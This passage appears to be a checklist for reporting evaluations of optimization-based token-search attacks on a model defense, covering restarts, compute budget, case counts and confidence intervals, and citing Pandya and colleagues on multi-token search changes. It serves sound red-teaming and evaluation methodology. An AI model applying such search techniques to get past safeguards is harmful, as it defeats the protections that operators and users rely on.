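- The number of restarts, and whether one success among them is enough. If a single run works 30 percent of the time, at least one of five independent runs will work 83 percent of the time. Pandya and colleagues also suggest searches that sometimes change several tokens at once.
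- The compute budget at each length, including the number of rounds and candidates, and whether the search took the whole defense into account.
- The number of cases, and any that they excluded. With 40 cases, a measured success rate of 50 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 35 to 65 percent.
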